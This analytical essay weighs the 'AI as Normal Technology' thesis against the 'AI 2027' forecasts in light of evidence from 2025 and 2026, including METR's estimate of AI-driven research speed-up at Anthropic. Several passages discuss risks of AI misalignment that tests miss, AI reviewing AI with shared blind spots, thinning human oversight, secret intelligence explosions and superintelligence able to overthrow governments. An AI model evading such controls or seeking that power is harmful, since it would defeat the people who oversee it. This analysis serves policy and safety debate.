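The joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor had been preparing with their opponents appeared in Asterisk Magazine on 12 November 2025. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of "AI 2027". Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the five together and wrote the first draft.

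The discussion began that July in a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Over two days, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

The events of the next few years may not show who is right. Narayanan and Kokotajlo both expected the economy of 2027 to look ordinary, so an ordinary economy that year would not settle their disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) add in the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, that each camp can explain away awkward evidence. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress can treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer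 and predict that the problem will soon disappear.

### Normal until strong AGI

The statement's first point is that AI will be a normal technology before strong artificial general intelligence (AGI). The five define strong AGI as AI systems that learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

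They expect normality until then because partial automation leaves bottlenecks. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the tasks AI can't do then limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does some share of AI research 100 times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. If that share is 50%, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. At 80% it goes about 5 times as fast, at 95% about 17 times, and at 99% about 50 times.

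Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, which supports the first point but also makes its boundary less clear. In a footnote, the "AI 2027" side says that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. It also expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. A system could do that and still be unable to run a farm or a hospital ward, so the danger this side fears could begin before anybody has built strong AGI as the statement defines it.

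The first point is still a concession from the superintelligence camp. In the summer, Scott Alexander had argued that professionals were adopting AI very quickly. He did not sign the statement, but his three colleagues did, agreeing that AI would continue to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the second point that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Strong AGI would by definition be as good as people at switching to new tasks, so people could no longer keep ahead of automation by moving to work that AI can't do.

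Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. The new condition is clearer. It is also easier to break than a condition ruling out a fast takeoff, because strong AGI only has to match top humans. The new condition largely settles the charge that the thesis leaves out the dangerous scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor say the thesis would not apply to a world with strong AGI in 2032, so nobody can fairly cite it as reassurance about that world.

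They do not say that such a world would end in catastrophe, or how likely it is. If half of the futures with strong AGI within a decade turn into the fast future in the decision table, open resilience is the best policy when the chance of such AGI is below 12.5%, and restriction is best when it is above about 33%. "AI 2027" puts the chance above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This implies no strong AGI before about 2075, and is the closest they have come to giving the date the AI Futures Project asked them for.

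The statement doesn't specify whether "developed and deployed" covers a company that builds strong AGI and uses it only for its own research. If such use doesn't count as deployment, the thesis would formally still apply after the event of most concern in "AI 2027". Counting it seems more sensible, because a million automated researchers would be at work whether or not the public could use them.

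Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that strong AGI could arrive more slowly. They say their framework could still help in the meantime, though the eventual outcome is too far off for anyone to foresee or plan for. So the condition concerns both what AI becomes and how long that takes.

### Whether strong AGI could come from a laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by scaling up language models. They think developing it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They also call AGI "a joint property of the system and its environment", which is a claim about what the term means, separate from their causal claim about feedback.

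Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the definition in May 2025, in their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone*. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They argue that people will be able to recognize AGI only in retrospect, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded as soon as it exploded.

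Narayanan had made a related argument to Cotra about AI that runs companies. He said a company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and if one copy of an AI is good at running a company, every rival can use another copy. Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative and gave an example from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. If researchers measured the share of open bugs that AI fixes, programmers would start giving AI every bug it could handle. The remaining bugs would be the ones it couldn't fix, so AI would never reach a fixed threshold on that measure.

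If AGI is partly a property of the world, strong AGI within a decade is improbable almost by definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor think society needs decades to adopt AI and nothing would count as AGI until it had. But this definition would not protect anyone, since a company could own a system capable of learning any job before society had let it do one, even though we wouldn't call the system AGI. The agreed condition would also be useless as a warning, because people would learn only after the event that the thesis had failed.

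The definition that all five accepted in November avoids most of this difficulty because it is mainly about the ability to learn and adapt. A medical graduate needs a licence to operate on patients, but how quickly she can learn surgery doesn't depend on having one. Testers could put an AI system and a capable new employee in the same unfamiliar workplace, with the same permissions, and compare how fast they learn. The rapid arrival of strong AGI is well defined by that standard, but whether it is improbable depends on whether AI can learn enough without years of contact with the world.

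There was little evidence on that claim. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model could become fluent in a language absent from its training data, using only a phrasebook. Cotra knew of one attempt but found it unsatisfying because it didn't aim for fluency. According to Second Thoughts, people who expect fast progress might reply that a system that becomes superb at programming in a laboratory will pick up general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other work.

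Toner and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility in which a company fully automates AI research but lacks the data to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere. AI companies have plenty of data on their own research but much less on other industries. OpenAI, for example, sent engineers to work directly with farmers in Iowa as part of a project with the tractor maker John Deere. The effects outside the company would come later than the change inside it, which could give governments time to respond if they knew what had happened.

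In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right and a laboratory could still produce something dangerous, because a system doesn't need experience of farming to break into computers or design its successor.

### The shared forecasts for the years to 2029

The five also made forecasts for the rest of the decade. The table lists them as of November 2025, with the strength of each commitment.

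| Forecast | How firmly they made it |
|---|---|
| A single AI system outscores the best human experts on every ability test used in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Possible by 2027 or 2028 |
| AI still can't reliably do simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website | Would not greatly surprise any of them at the end of 2029 |
| AI is still too unreliable for uses that demand very high assurance | Possible in 2029 |
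| Nobody has built strong AGI | Probable until 2029 |
| The world looks much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently | Probable in early 2029 |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | Expected, with no date |

Several of these forecasts could hardly turn out wrong, because they only call an outcome possible or unsurprising. The forecast about science could more easily turn out wrong, and events in 2026 have cast more doubt on it than on the others.

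The camps also drew different conclusions from the forecasts they shared. Narayanan and Kapoor think a perfect score on a programming test is weak evidence that AI can replace a software engineer. The "AI 2027" team agrees that there is an important gap between test scores and practical value, but thinks it is smaller. They treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So if AI did reach top scores on the tests, only the "AI 2027" team would expect it to matter much.

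Both sides agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but they could still disagree widely about how likely it was. The "AI 2027" side accepted the statement "only barely". In November 2025 the median date for strong AGI was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published "AI 2027" that April. None of these figures are their current views. Someone with a median of 2030 could give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, while a sceptic gave it 1%, and both could agree that it would "probably not" arrive by then. That difference matters far more than the agreement to a government deciding whether to prepare.

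The five said they were working together on measurements that would show which future was coming. It is unclear what became of this project. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) describes a new programme for testing AI on open-ended, real-world tasks. Narayanan, Kapoor and fifteen others wrote the paper behind it, and none of them wrote "AI 2027". In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation, and said adapting to advanced AI would require evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other things.

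### The shared policies

The five agreed more easily on policy, because most of the measures make sense in either future. They say that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They want more alignment research, but also controls that don't depend on alignment. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe.

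Current AI should therefore not have autonomous control of critical systems. The statement's examples are data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. "AI 2027" would consider handing over important decisions later, once somebody had rigorously shown that the AI was safe. Narayanan himself expects competition to push chief executives into following AI's advice, which may make the rule hard to keep even for companies. The two sides still disagree about whether controls without alignment would work on AI much more capable than people.

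In the statement, the five call for laws requiring leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and for independent auditors to evaluate systems during training and at the end of it. They also support protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government, all of which have parallels in later laws and bills. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI and partly because people learn its weaknesses.

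The list leaves out licences, pauses and limits on open models, the measures the camps had argued over. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were open to companies voluntarily submitting their models for testing before release, which they thought could give defenders more time, but they still opposed relying on nonproliferation.

In the last of the eleven points, all five say that a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar", would be bad, and that governments should be on the lookout for one. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that one will happen. Their signature doesn't mean they have raised their estimate of the danger, since a person can want governments to watch for something without expecting it to happen.

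But the statement also calls rapid secret progress "potentially catastrophic", which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's original claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. They could answer that the danger comes from secrecy, because nobody can oversee or prepare for a system they don't know about. That is plausible, but governments would still have a reason to care how fast research is going inside AI companies. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that self-improvement might have some sudden effects while AI spread slowly through most of society, and asked for early warning systems.

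Such a system would be difficult to build. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from programming through experiments and new ideas to overall strategy. They know of no tests for the top two rungs, and progress on those may barely show until shortly before full automation. Better clues would come from inside the companies, such as how much computing power they spend on experiments designed by AI, or how far their private models are ahead of their public ones. When the report came out in January 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to reveal. Compulsory disclosure could help, but it might also lead company lawyers to restrict what staff tell officials informally. Neither the workshop nor the joint statement settled what a government should do if it found that an intelligence explosion had begun.

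## 2026: whether the conditions of the thesis still hold

The normal technology thesis is reassuring as long as companies do not rapidly automate AI research, AI does not work alone for long on anything important, and AI spreads slowly through society. Events in 2026 cast the most doubt on the condition about AI research and the least on the one about slow spread.

### An outside look at one laboratory

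In August 2026 Anthropic hosted staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, who spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team equaled about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

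In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

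A company can also speed up AI progress by buying more chips. Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI was causing the acceleration, because the jump in ability with Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though they think other factors mattered more in late 2025.

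The estimate has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion, or that rival companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

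Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

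METR's record makes its judgement more credible. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for failing to support its conclusion, and said that a staff survey in the report was little evidence about the overall risk. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the speed-up from AI below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speed-up above twofold plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

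Ajeya Cotra, who questioned Narayanan in 2025 and now works at METR, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. A separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

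### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project responded within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimating that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) By this estimate, actual progress was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

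The group forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. In November, the update's six writers all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

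They used several methods to reach a date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of test score | July or December 2027 |
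| Use a simple model of self-improvement by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if AI can keep improving without more chips |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extrapolate from one company's record over a short period. Several also leave out further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late as well as too early.

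The forecast depends heavily on how the speed-up from AI grows. In one version of the full model, the group assumes that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the speed-up keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will reach 2.7 in November 2027, which would be a major change if it lasted, but not an explosion. But the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, and if it keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, the speed-up will be about 9.6 by the same date. Two data points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

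METR's figure also greatly surprised the group. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. Suppose an assessment like METR's has a 60% chance of producing such a figure if the speed-up is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who trusted the old model should then raise the 4% to 20%. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they decided the model was wrong, but they couldn't establish why. They had other evidence too, though they call METR's report the biggest single influence.

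Their forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI slipped from 2028 to 2030 during 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. The dates refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but they show how much a year's evidence can move a forecast.

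Narayanan and Kapoor warned about such changes of mind in AI as Normal Technology, asking how reliable people's evidence can be if one update to one product changes their view of where AI is going. The warning applies as much to people who rushed towards superintelligence after METR's report as to those who rushed away from it after GPT-5. But METR measured the speed of AI research directly, so its report is much more relevant to the condition at issue than a product launch is.

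### What Claude does inside Anthropic

In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, the company announced that Claude was contributing significantly to building its successor (ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026).

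More code does not mean the same increase in research, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from that figure. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, researchers could only double the number of projects even if coding took no time. They would then have no use for more than twice as much code. Since engineers produce eight times as much, the extra code is presumably useful. Under a common assumption in economics about how far one kind of work can replace another, researchers' output would rise to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its previous level.

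The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as valuable as the old. When code takes less effort to write, people write code they would not have bothered with before. One reader told Kwa that AI let their team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute.

Researchers need computing power as well as code, so the pace of progress may rise only with the square root of their productivity. If so, they must be about 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold, which is why Lifland and colleagues consider the figure of 1.7 more significant than it sounds.

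Anthropic's best results are in experiments with a fixed goal. It regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up for real training.

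In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

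Choosing what to work on remains harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers took an unproductive detour, then asked various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a detour at one decision in ten, the model would choose better than they do at about 24% of all decisions, which would make it useful to researchers but would not justify replacing them.

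Anthropic argues that automation could still speed up progress a great deal without good judgement, since most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But its own experience supports the idea of bottlenecks, since human code review became one as soon as Claude began writing so much code, and employees had far more ideas than they could pursue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how METR's finding fits with Anthropic's experience.

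### How far the loop might run

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about how long self-improvement would last. In their November conversation with Patel, Erdil said the dispute is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and this self-improvement continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

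METR's findings don't refute him, since a loop can start strongly and still run out of easy improvements, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. The assessment measured the speed of progress during one year, which doesn't show whether the fiftieth improvement will be much harder to find than the fifth.

Christiano, who argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely, now gives some of the most alarming figures. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

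| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | About 33% |
| Erdil | A software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% |

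The estimates are for different events, and only Christiano's event includes the power to do harm. All of these people also study very powerful AI for a living, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for expecting such estimates to be too high. Still, Erdil is the sceptic in this group, and his range includes 16.7%, the probability at which restriction becomes the best policy in the decision table. If only half of such explosions led to the fast future, his range would be 5% to 10%, which includes 6.25%, the probability at which shared measures become better than open resilience.

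Many people who use AI at work see nothing like this. One reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day, because the reader did and was "not seeing" the change at all. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agreed that current models' weak ability to learn limits their productivity and that GPT-6 could not automate all office work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. The reader and Anthropic's staff could both be describing their experience accurately, since the staff have better models and far more computing power than an ordinary customer. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that nothing had changed apart from a single jump with Mythos.

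### Whether AI works alone

METR also measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by itself, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take people an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

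These are the lengths of tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, one that completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 1.8 hours 90% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a researcher who can easily discard failures, but not for a hospital, so the same model can work alone for a day in a laboratory and need constant supervision elsewhere.

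Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and that it still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, even translation or customer support. Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed especially easy to automate.

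However, supervision is getting thinner inside Anthropic. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, so no one person could have checked it as closely as their own work. Claude now also reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is impressive, because excellent engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have got through.

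Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using AI to monitor AI, but they meant a simpler, more reliable system watching a more capable one. If the AI that writes a change and the AI that reviews it are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots. Suppose the writer puts a serious flaw into one change in 100 and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, one change in 1,000 gets through with a flaw. If the reviewer misses half of the flaws because it shares the writer's weaknesses, the rate rises to five in 1,000.

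Narayanan had said that AI leading teams or moving large sums of money would change his views. Anthropic's published evidence doesn't show AI doing either. People still set the direction and decide which results to trust. But the company says the human role is narrowing at each step, and it expects people to stop writing code altogether.

### A forecast about science

In the joint statement of November 2025, both camps thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

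The problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Each of the formula's n variables is either true or false, so there are 2^n combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but many theorists believed in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm refutes the hypothesis. 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a formula with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That is still far too many for any computer, so the discovery matters mainly for theory.

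If theoretical computer science counts as science, the forecast has failed more than two years early. Its signatories could say that they meant something broader, such as AI that regularly makes discoveries in biology or physics. This is their more reasonable defence, since one algorithm doesn't show that AI can do science in general. They could also say that the system was not fully independent because people built and ran it, but this defence is weak because no AI system could ever be independent in that sense.

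The 3-SAT algorithm is also better evidence of independence than the more famous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem about prime numbers, a few weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits that proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge together. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This collaboration fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people working with AI tools, although the tool can now help solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

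### What mathematics can test

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow mainly because many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. Mathematics has almost none of these bottlenecks. A model can try thousands of approaches without hurting anyone, a proof checker can confirm the answer, and no one has to consult patients or regulators. Progress in mathematics is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly AI could develop a drug or reform a tax system.

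It also fits Narayanan's distinction between tasks limited by computation, such as chess, and tasks limited by missing knowledge. Mathematics now looks much more like chess than many people had thought. A defender of the thesis can accept this and still make the same claims about hospitals.

AI research is the difficult case because it needs experiments, but they run on computers. Narayanan himself made an exception for it in the Bankless debate. Its narrower tasks, such as making training code faster, are nearly as easy to check as a proof. Deciding whether a promising method will still work at a thousand times the scale is harder, because finding out may cost millions of dollars in computing power. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore fairly good evidence that AI will automate large parts of AI research, but weaker evidence that it will automate all of it.

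Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. A theorem can't test this claim, because the claim depends on skills transferring from the data centre to the world. Narayanan had told Cotra that the most convincing test would be a real-world skill that AI developed mostly in a laboratory. Erdil predicts that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would come closer to meeting Narayanan's test, especially if they needed little practice with real laundry.

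Testing the original essay's predictions about election forecasting and persuasion would also tell us more than another theorem, since chance and people's resistance limit what computation can achieve in those areas. The results described in *ai is not normal technology* refute neither prediction. Even if both are correct, they do little to make automated AI research less likely, because a system can design a better model without being able to predict an election.

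### Fast adoption and slow effects

Scientists are a good group to study for external bottlenecks because they use AI heavily and also depend on experiments. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

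Research can speed up even as the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI lets it think of 15 and test 12, it gets 20% more results while its backlog grows by three a month. The survey therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the slowest stage limits the gain, but it doesn't measure the gain. The seven hours saved is also the scientists' own estimate, and Anthropic notes that METR has found such estimates can be too optimistic.

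The effects on jobs are just as unclear. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible.

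Employers who expect AI to take over some work would probably stop hiring beginners before they dismissed experienced staff. The American and French findings could therefore reflect the start of a large change or most of a small one. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI has not caused the general loss of jobs that would be clear evidence against slow diffusion.

Software security shows that slow diffusion can be dangerous too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that maintain important software. In the first weeks the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a later, critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in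 Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to software maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

Some of those reports may be recent or wrong, so the gap could be smaller. Still, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, whereas defenders have to test each fix and persuade users to install it. In this case, the slow steps between capability and impact hold back defence more than attack. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that such steps exist, but they usually present them as a source of safety.

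### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor changed the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their central claim. In 2025 Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual patterns of diffusion. In 2026 he and Kapoor still regarded human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. The surveys of scientists and workers give them little reason to change that view.

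Narayanan and his colleagues have become more open about what would limit the thesis. Narayanan now defends the framework only as long as no discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and in announcing STABL they asked for evidence on how likely that is. Their judgement in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement now looks doubtful. A company that has doubled its pace of progress, mostly because of AI, has not achieved it but is hard to describe as nowhere close.

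### How likely each condition is now

Rapid automation of AI research, once only a prediction, is probably under way at one company. The main doubts are how much of the speed-up is real, since METR's broader comparison gives only 1.4, and whether AI will learn to choose research directions well. The chance of full automation within a few years should be clearly higher than it was in 2025, even for someone who discounts the AI Futures Project's dates.

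AI already works alone for long periods on tasks where failures do little harm and answers are easy to check, so the thesis's condition about autonomy no longer holds for those tasks. In most high-stakes work, people still supervise AI, partly because it is unreliable and partly because they choose to. Unreliability will become less of a reason to supervise as models improve, and Anthropic's experience with code review suggests that people may also choose to supervise less as supervision slows the work down.

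Slow diffusion is still the most secure condition, if it means slow effects on the economy. Use of AI has spread quickly, but employment and scientific output have not yet changed much. This makes a sudden economic transformation less likely, but it is little reassurance about a danger that begins in an AI company.

Even modest changes like these can affect policy. The AI Futures Project's alarm depends on three steps: automated AI research, a large jump in capability, and power over people. Someone who gave each step an independent 30% chance in 2025 would have given the fast future a 2.7% chance. At that probability, open resilience is the best policy in the decision table. If the evidence from Anthropic raises only the first step's chance, to 80%, the overall probability rises to 7.2%, and shared measures are better. For someone who started at 45% for each step, the same change would raise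 the overall probability from about 9% to 16.2%, just below the level at which restriction becomes the best policy in the table.

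## Autumn 2026: whether the worst outcomes need an intelligence explosion

The charge against Narayanan and Kapoor rests on the assumption that most of the danger from AI lies in a fast takeoff. In the first illustration of a conditional forecast, a fast takeoff accounted for about 92% of the danger because the chance of catastrophe without one was only 0.2%. If that chance is 5% instead, the share falls to about 31%. Above about 2.2%, most of the danger lies in gradual progress. Critics could then no longer complain that a forecast of gradual progress leaves out most of the danger, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that gradual progress is safe.

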